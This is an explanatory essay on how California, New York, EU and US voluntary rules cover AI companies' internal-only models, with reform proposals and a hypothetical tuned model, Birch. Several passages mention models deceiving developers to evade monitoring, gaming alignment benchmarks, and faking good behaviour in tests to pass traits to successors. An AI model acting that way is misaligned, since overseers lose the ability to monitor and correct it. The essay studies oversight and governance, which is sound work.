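California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and notifies the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

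These summaries cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company that had doubled its researchers' speed with a specialised model would not have to report the improvement unless it affected one of these risks. Officials also get no underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper point out that the law gives them no independent way to check a company's account.

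Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and the form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. Most of the incidents on the law's list involve harm, such as a death caused by a stolen model. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception could happen entirely in-house, before anyone was hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

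Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer who used a staff-only model every day but had no such responsibility might not be protected.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of deployment, so it treats fine-tuned versions the same way. The laws still differ in several ways that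 could affect what officials learn about in-house models.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives summaries of risk from in-house use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can change the three-month schedule | The developer | The developer, if the office agrees |
| Sharing the summaries with other agencies | No express provision | At the office's discretion |
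| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Registration of large developers | None | Required |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None |

The agreement of New York's office matters because a company that set its own timetable might report only once a year. Information about an in-house model could also be shared more widely in New York, where the office must consider sending the summaries to the attorney general. California's provision on sharing mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not these summaries.

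New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes. A model trained in California would probably count if employees in a New York office used it. A company might be able to avoid the law for an in-house model by keeping the model out of its New York offices.

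Large developers have to register by January 1, 2027, and renew their registration every two years. Registration shows the state which companies the law covers, but Kwon and Casper note that it does not show what models those companies use in-house.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a team to enforce the law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading AI companies.

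Both states require a developer to explain how it reviews a model's risks before deciding to deploy the model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper consider this the most important ambiguity in the two laws, since the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how many of them use it or how much they rely on it. But the ambiguity affects only that review. The duty to send summaries refers simply to internal use, so a company could not avoid it by arguing that only 20 people had access to a model.

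### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, which include the software around a model. The rules for systems apply when a company puts one into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use". Pistillo reads that phrase as covering internal deployment in the EU, and Kwon and Casper agree.

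It is less clear whether the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to in-house models. The Act's scope refers only to placing general-purpose models on the market, which developers don't seem to do with in-house models. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. This could cover most in-house models in regular use, because staff rarely use a model without tools or access to company files.

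However, the same recital makes an exception for a developer's own model used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarised staff meetings might well qualify. It is less clear whether a model that repaired the training code for the company's main product would. A regulator could argue that the product depends on this work, and the company could reply that its engineers would manage without the model, only more slowly. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not themselves create duties, so neither the broad rule nor the exception settles whether the law covers a given in-house model.

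Developers might also rely on two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this doesn't help a company whose staff use a system for real work, because the system is already in service. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

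A company could claim that a model tuned to help its AI researchers fits the exemption in Article 2(6) exactly. Kwon and Casper, following Pistillo, think the exemption is meant for something narrower, such as a model that scientists deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. On their reading, speeding up work on a commercial model is product development. The words "sole purpose" support this reading if the model is also used to maintain software that customers use. The company has a stronger case if the model is used only to run experiments.

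The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds detail for the companies that have signed it. For models with systemic risk, the most capable category, signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They may have to evaluate a model again if there is a change in its training compute, the computing power used to run it, or the tools available to it. Repeated evaluation suits specialised models better than a test at release does, because developers specialise a model by tuning it and connecting it to new tools.

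The Code also requires a detailed Model Report, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, when a company places a model on the market. For models used only in-house, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the company's general description of its safety processes and reports of any serious incidents. But if Recital 97 means that an in-house model counts as on the market, the company should have to provide a Model Report for it too. How much European regulators learn may depend on how they interpret the word "essential" in the recital's exception.

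### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding, and it leaves open the possibility that its commitments will later become law.

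The signatories agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. They also committed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The controls should also prevent models from hacking into technical systems in unintended ways.

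Because the accord refers to training, it covers models before their release, which SB 53's public reports do not. A staff-only model that the company retrains every week would be covered while the retraining continued. If the company stopped retraining it but kept using it, coverage would depend on whether "deployment" includes internal use. The passages quoted in the press do not define the word, so the reading suggested by Stix and colleagues could affect whether the model is covered.

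The original accord had no dates. In early December the six companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
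| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait a year for the first findings. The auditor's reports would go to the board committee, and the commitments do not require the company to publish them or send them to the government. The auditor judges whether the controls work, so it may need to know which in-house models they cover, but not how much better those models are than public ones.

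### Safety frameworks and the companies' own thresholds

Developers first wrote safety frameworks as voluntary policies, but California and New York now require large developers to publish them. Both laws list ten subjects a framework must address, three of which directly concern in-house models: reviewing risks before extensive internal use, protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the developer's oversight. California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects, while New York's requires a detailed description of how the developer "handles" them.

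A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. This gives a company's promises about in-house models some legal force, but it may also discourage specific promises, because a commitment to test every staff-only version within a week is easier to break than a promise to test versions "as appropriate".

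The company also decides which capabilities count as dangerous and when a changed model needs a new assessment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a framework to explain how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to require a new public report. The EU Code lets signatories define their own risk tiers and how much risk they will accept. It requires them to update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their earlier case for the model's safety.

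Kwon and Casper warn that a series of small changes may never trigger a new assessment. Suppose a company's rule is to reassess a model whenever a retraining raises its success rate on the company's own tasks by five percentage points. The model starts the year at 40% and gains one point in each weekly retraining. By the end of March it has reached 53% without triggering a reassessment. If the rule had compared each version with the last one assessed, the company would have had to reassess the model in the fifth week.

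Anthropic's framework left it free to decide whether to release Mythos Preview, but the company has also gone beyond the law by covering models used only in-house in its public risk reports. SB 53 would have allowed it to send a confidential summary instead. METR could have worried about Anthropic's in-house models anyway, but the early-warning threshold for AI research that Anthropic published allowed METR to hold the company to its own standard.

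### A tuned version of a released model

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical models Alder and Birch rebuilds Birch by training the released version of Alder on company code. The developer updates the new Birch every week and lets only staff use it. Alder took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The company earns billions of dollars a year and has signed the EU Code and the White House accord. Its staff in California, New York and the EU use Birch.

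| Rule | Does it cover Birch? | Who would learn that Birch exists? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE transparency reports | No, because no third party gets it | Nobody |
| SB 53 and RAISE summaries of internal risk | Yes | State officials, if the summary mentions Birch |
| RAISE registration | It covers the company, not the model | Nobody |
| SB 53 and RAISE incident reports | Yes, after a critical safety incident | State officials |
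| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, unless an exception applies | EU regulators, if a Model Report is due, after a serious incident or on request |
| White House accord | Yes, at least while training continues | Probably the auditor and the board committee |

A government would most likely hear about Birch through the summaries, but they could easily leave it out. Neither state requires a list of in-house models, so the company could make one assessment of all the models its staff use and report a single conclusion. Even if a summary did mention Birch, the company would produce about 13 new versions of it before the next summary.

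Alder's transparency report describes the version that customers use, and the company does not have to add that it later made another version, Birch, for staff. The EU Code could require more, because Birch has new training and tools, but Alder would have to accept that Birch falls within the Act and that the changes are material. Regulators can also ask for further documents, though they would need some reason to suspect that Birch existed.

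Only a serious incident would bring more attention. If Birch deleted a week of experimental results by mistake, the company would probably have nothing to report to either state. But if Birch deceived staff to avoid monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have to tell California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. The public might never learn that the model involved was Birch. Beginning in January 2027, California's office must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines information about such incidents. New York's reports begin a year later.

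None of these rules would require the company to tell its customers about Birch. The two states' bans on misleading statements also would not clearly stop it from claiming that its engineers use the same models as everyone else, because the bans cover only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's own framework.

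## Proposals for disclosure and oversight

Under current law, a company's staff could use a model like Birch every day without the company ever telling the public. Some researchers want companies to publish more about their in-house models or let outsiders inspect them. Others want to restrict how companies may use these models.

### Regular reports

Charnock and colleagues make a detailed proposal for reports on any model that does privileged tasks such as AI R&D. They sort the questions a developer should answer into four categories:

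- Capabilities: whether in-house models are fine-tuned or distilled versions of public ones, how they score on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI R&D, and where their abilities differ from those of public models.
- Usage: which tasks staff give the models, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors, and how they score on tests for misalignment.
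- Governance: which uses the company forbids, which staff have access, and what the company does when a model behaves in a worrying way.

One proposal calls for a report after every significant change in how a company uses its in-house models, and at least every 90 days. It favors a separate report over a new section in system cards because companies publish those only when they release a model, so one kept in-house, such as Birch, would never get a card.

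Answering the question about fine-tuning would reveal that Birch exists, so this proposal can uncover specialisation. But that question is not among the four that Charnock and colleagues would prioritise if companies will not answer them all. One of the four is how in-house models differ from public ones in "relevant domains". Their example is a leap in cyberattack skills, so a company could truthfully answer that Birch had made no such leap. The benchmarks they suggest, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for software, might not reveal much either, since Google's GfG was only slightly better than ordinary Gemini at fixing public software.

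Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many models a company was using in-house and how long it had used each, but gave these questions lower priority. That is a pity, because a company could answer both easily. The length of use would show release lags, and a full count would make it harder to leave Birch out.

Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, designed a single risk report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house, and would argue in it that this use was safe. The researchers say harm requires three risk factors to occur together with at least one of two threat vectors. The developer would report signs of danger for each combination of factor and vector. Signs of insider threats would go mainly to regulators.

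Charnock and colleagues describe how the same design handles frequent changes. The company updates its report when something undermines its earlier case for safety, with longer updates for larger increases in capability or risk. If little has changed, a quarterly report can mostly reaffirm the last one.

Maheshwari and colleagues let the report focus on the most capable or riskiest in-house model to keep the work manageable. If the company was also testing Alder's successor, the report might cover only the successor, and readers would learn about a release lag but not about Birch. Birch would belong in the report if its access to training code made it the riskiest model, but the company itself would decide that.

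METR has published a proposal to tell the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a short news summary, reports that METR wants developers to share more about their training processes and in-house capabilities, even for models they do not release publicly. Sensitive details could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. If the purpose is to track loss of control, a company should have to disclose an in-house model that can start training runs or change monitoring software, but might not have to disclose one that only repairs code unusually fast.

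Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too soon to discuss auditing. Companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them. Cotra therefore wants companies to disclose the evidence itself, so that safety standards don't rest on private judgement. Specialisation is easier to audit than safety, because an auditor could already establish whether Birch exists, what data it was trained on and how it compares with Alder.

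The most extreme proposal is "total research transparency", which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes in its plan for a deal between the United States and China. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see roughly anything that any AI researcher could see, including training code, and could run the same experiments, including fine-tuning. The plan needs an agreement that the two governments have not made.

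### Evaluators inside the company

Readers have to take a company's word for what is in its report. Charnock and colleagues concede this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use a written record against them. This is less reassuring in Birch's case, since few outsiders could ever discover a false statement about it. Omissions are even harder to catch. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the company's long reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

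*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a future law. One calls for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Another is that companies should assess a frontier model's risks each time they start training one or using one internally. This would cover models before release, though a company might argue that a weekly retraining of Birch did not produce a "new frontier model".

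Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators test them and publish their findings. To check a claim that no in-house model can change training code without human review, for example, an evaluator would need a list of all in-house models, including Birch, and their permissions. Apollo Research warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings.

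Evaluators can examine a single model or a whole company, and the choice affects what they can find. METR compares testing before release to crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. After its study of four companies in early 2026, METR (2026) concluded that periodically assessing a whole company looked much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its release. Unlike an assessment of Alder, a company-wide assessment could find Birch.

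In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank regulators. Banks listen to regulators because governments can impose serious penalties, and a private evaluator has no such power. The company may also control what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic redacted nothing from an October review of its August risk report, but it had the right to veto the entire review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

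Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf's objection, because they would legally require evaluators and let the government block internal training and use as well as releases. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports both ideas but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

### Access for outside researchers

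Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* instead proposes letting outsiders use the best in-house models for their own work. They would include safety researchers, evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers and academics, but not the general public or rival developers. Nardo thinks equal access might be worth more to these organisations than ten times as many staff.

Senior employees at AI companies told Nardo that outside organisations could best prepare by improving their security. Nardo doubts this would be enough, because the obstacles keep changing. Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos Preview because they ran critical infrastructure, not because they had the best security. Some evaluators are already secure enough to test unreleased models, but as far as Nardo knows, they cannot use the best of these models to speed up their own research.

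One commenter distinguishes between using a model and studying it. Researchers who study a model benefit more from being able to fine-tune it or look at its internal workings. The commenter expects companies to make such access safer because they themselves will want to rely less on trusting every employee.

Access to a general in-house model would let outsiders measure release lag directly. To detect specialisation, they would also need Birch and enough of the company's code and tools to test it properly. Evaluators' own access is not always public. METR disclosed that OpenAI had let it test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, but commenters on Nardo's post disagreed about whether evaluators should always disclose such access. Disclosure could attract thieves and prompt other organisations to ask for the same treatment. But a company can easily refuse such requests, and readers cannot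 interpret a result without knowing which version evaluators tested.

### Limits on what staff may use

Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for AI R&D, on the grounds that a model not safe enough for the public should not be used to build the next one. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, backs a similar rule for models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research. The post acknowledges that companies learn about a model's alignment by using it themselves, but favors doing this in lower-stakes work than AI R&D.

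For AI research, Brinton's rule would eliminate release lag and forbid Birch, but somebody would still need to check which models researchers were using to detect violations. The company could also get around the ban on Birch by putting its private knowledge in files for Alder's harness to look up. Or it could offer Birch for sale at a very high price, knowing that outsiders would have little use for it without the company's code.

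Anthropic is trying a much weaker restriction. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. Amodei suggests that a future law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

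Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the delay would be shorter than that, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, each wait costs

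days lost = 14 × (1 − 1/*r*).

If *r* is 1.2, each wait costs 2.3 days and six cost 14 days. Lifland's more detailed model gives a similar answer.

| Wait before use in capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The 14-day estimates assume that the company keeps waiting as progress accelerates, and the 60–90-day estimates assume that the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland wants a longer wait but thinks the experiment is good practice.

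Anthropic's pledge may not affect specialised models, because it covers models that advance the frontier and a version of Alder tuned on company code might not. If the wait did apply to each weekly version of Birch, researchers would use one that was two weeks old. The wording also leaves unclear whether researchers may use snapshots before training ends. An evaluator would also have to distinguish capabilities research from other work, which is hard when the same code supports both. If Anthropic announced the start of each wait, outsiders could work out the time from the end of training to release, but they would learn nothing about specialisation.

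The wait is voluntary and applies to only one company. In September, after earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

### The dispute over delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding a new model from the public because it seems dangerous may do more harm than good unless the company also slows development and internal use.

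The argument starts with a company using a model in-house for AI research, where it helps create a more capable successor. If the first model has bad goals or secretly serves a few people, it can pass these traits on to the successor. By the time the company tests the successor for release, it may be too late to intervene, and the successor might be able to fake good behaviour in the tests.

Delay also has drawbacks, according to the post. The public and politicians have less time to react to what AI can do, outside safety researchers work with weaker tools, and a few people keep control of the best models. Sharing a model with selected partners would avoid only some of these drawbacks.

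The main reason to delay release is that people could misuse the model to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The post acknowledges that delay reduces this risk for weeks or months. It describes the effect over one to five years as unclear, since wider release also helps defenders, and says delay is probably harmful in the long run. It adds that the balance may differ between fields. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but developers can block dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders than blocking dangerous cybersecurity requests would cause.

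The author judged that Mythos Preview posed little risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. Anthropic disagreed at the time. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly now think their companies' newer in-house models are too dangerous to release, and an argument based on the low risk from Mythos Preview does not apply to those models.

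Release can also help rival developers. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, but says the benefits are probably larger. It suggests blocking use of the public version for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has tried to do. This would help prevent a race, but it would also maintain the gap between staff and public access for AI research, the area where the post describes such a gap as most worrying.

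The post mainly recommends that companies not delay a model's release while carrying on as usual internally. Someone who thinks the model is too dangerous to release can still accept this. One reader concluded that companies should delay development and internal use rather than hurry releases. Another commenter, on Nardo's post, saw ending public access as a step towards an eventual pause, provided that safety organisations kept their access.

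None of this affects specialisation much. Even if the company released Alder on the day its staff got it, Birch would still be available only to staff.

### Objections to disclosure

A description of Birch could give away trade secrets. If competitors learned that a company had trained a model on its failed experiments, they might copy the idea. Charnock and colleagues reply that public reports can stay general while auditors and regulators get the details through secure channels, as they do in other industries. The company could also tell regulators about a new model immediately and the public a little later. Google's paper on GfG shows that a company can publish a great deal about a specialised model without publishing the code it was trained on. Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment show that a company may be much less willing to share details of its AI research.

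Disclosure could also speed up rivals. If a company reported that it had moved much of its computing to in-house models, its competitors might do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rough or normalised figure, or giving the exact one only to regulators and to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. A normalised figure would protect the company's plans but could still reveal the shift to its rivals, so sharing the exact figure confidentially seems better in this case.

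Details of safeguards could help a thief, or a misaligned model, get past them. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let companies publish how they train models to behave well, but share the specifics of monitoring only with trusted outsiders. Giving outsiders access to the models is riskier than giving them reports, because each new account is another way in. The commenter who favours fine-tuning access thinks the risk is manageable if there are few outsiders, perhaps a fifth as many as the employees who already have access.

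Charnock and colleagues expect reporting to take the most work at the start, when a company has to list its in-house models. Later reports could reuse existing test results and the confidential summaries that California and New York require, though the paper doesn't estimate how much money or staff time reporting would take. To save effort, a company could run the benchmarks only after major updates or every 90 days. For Birch, that could mean one round of tests a quarter instead of 13. A company could then choose to test an unusually weak or well-behaved version, but a regulator could prevent this by picking the date.

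A duty to report problems might also discourage companies from looking for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep some findings confidential, which would make companies less nervous about scrutiny. The public would then depend on the reviewers to insist on changes.

### What to ask for

In-house models can differ from public ones in five ways, and developers would need to disclose a different fact to reveal each one. The table lists one possible set of requirements.

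| Difference | Fact that would reveal it | Who could receive it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier access | Date when staff first used each model | Regulators at once; the public at release, or after a set time if there is none | Compare the date with access logs |
| Private training data | Whether the company tuned the model on its own data, and how it compares with the newest public model on the company's tasks | The public gets the kinds of data and overall results; evaluators get the rest | Inspect training records and rerun both models on tasks newer than the data |
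| Harness | Tools, files and permissions that only the staff version has | The public gets a general description; evaluators get the full list | Inspect the settings and run the same weights in both harnesses |
| Fewer restrictions | Subjects on which staff face fewer refusals or filters | The public gets the broad subjects; regulators and evaluators get the details | Send the same requests to both versions |
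| More computing power per task | Typical and maximum use per task, compared with customers' use | The public gets a rough ratio; evaluators get the figures | Compare the figures with usage records and rerun tasks at a customer's budget |

The first row would show only release lag, the second would show specialisation of the weights, and the third specialisation through tools. If a company never releases a model, there would be no release lag to calculate, but the date of first use would still show how long staff had been using it.

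The comparison in the second row should use the same harness and computing budget for both models. Otherwise, the company could hide a difference by giving the tuned model fewer tokens.

### A sample disclosure

Here is a short quarterly report on the version of Birch that the company makes by tuning the released Alder. All the details are invented.

| Question | Public summary | Confidential details |
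|---|---|---|
| Period | July 1 to September 30 | Dates of all 13 weekly versions |
| Relation to public models | Fine-tuned from Alder | Exact starting version and training records |
| First use by staff | May 18 | Access log for each version |
| Plans for release | None | Any plans to train public models on Birch's output |
| Training data | Company code, code reviews and research records | Amounts, sources and exclusions |
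| Company tasks completed | Birch 60%, Alder 30%, on 200 tasks newer than the training data | The tasks, with each model's answers |
| Public programming benchmark | Birch 71%, Alder 70% | Results of every attempt |
| Users and uses | About 2,000 staff; repairing training code and analysing experiments | Use by team |
| Permissions | Can edit code and start small training runs; cannot start large ones | Full list of permissions |
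| Restrictions | No filter on AI R&D; other filters as in Alder | Filter settings and exceptions |
| Computing power | About eight times as much per task as Alder's business customers use | Median and maximum tokens per task |
| Human review | An expert reviewed 64% of its changes to training code; another AI model checked the rest | Review methods and faults found later |
| Safety tests | Repeated on two versions, including prompts that resemble company code | Results and known weaknesses |
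| Outside check | An evaluator reran 50 company tasks of its own choosing | The evaluator's full report |

Birch and Alder score almost the same on the public benchmark but differ by 30 points on the company tasks, give or take about nine points if the results are independent. The company ran both models with the same tools and token limits, so the gap comes from training. Staff also use far more computing power in practice, so their real advantage over Alder's customers could be larger.

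The public summary gives competitors little help, because it shows that tuning on research records may be worthwhile but not which records mattered or how the company used them. If the company still objected to publishing the 60% and 30% figures, the evaluator could give them to regulators and state publicly that Birch was much better at the company's own work. Politicians and the public would still learn that staff had a better model for this work and that the company had no plans to release it.

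The human review figure might embarrass the company, because another AI model was the only check on more than a third of Birch's changes to training code. A regulator would want to know whether those changes were trivial, and the confidential details should make that clear.

The company could report honestly on Birch and still fail to mention a second staff-only model. To check for one, an evaluator would need to compare the models in the report with a list of every model running on the company's computers, including those in small research teams.
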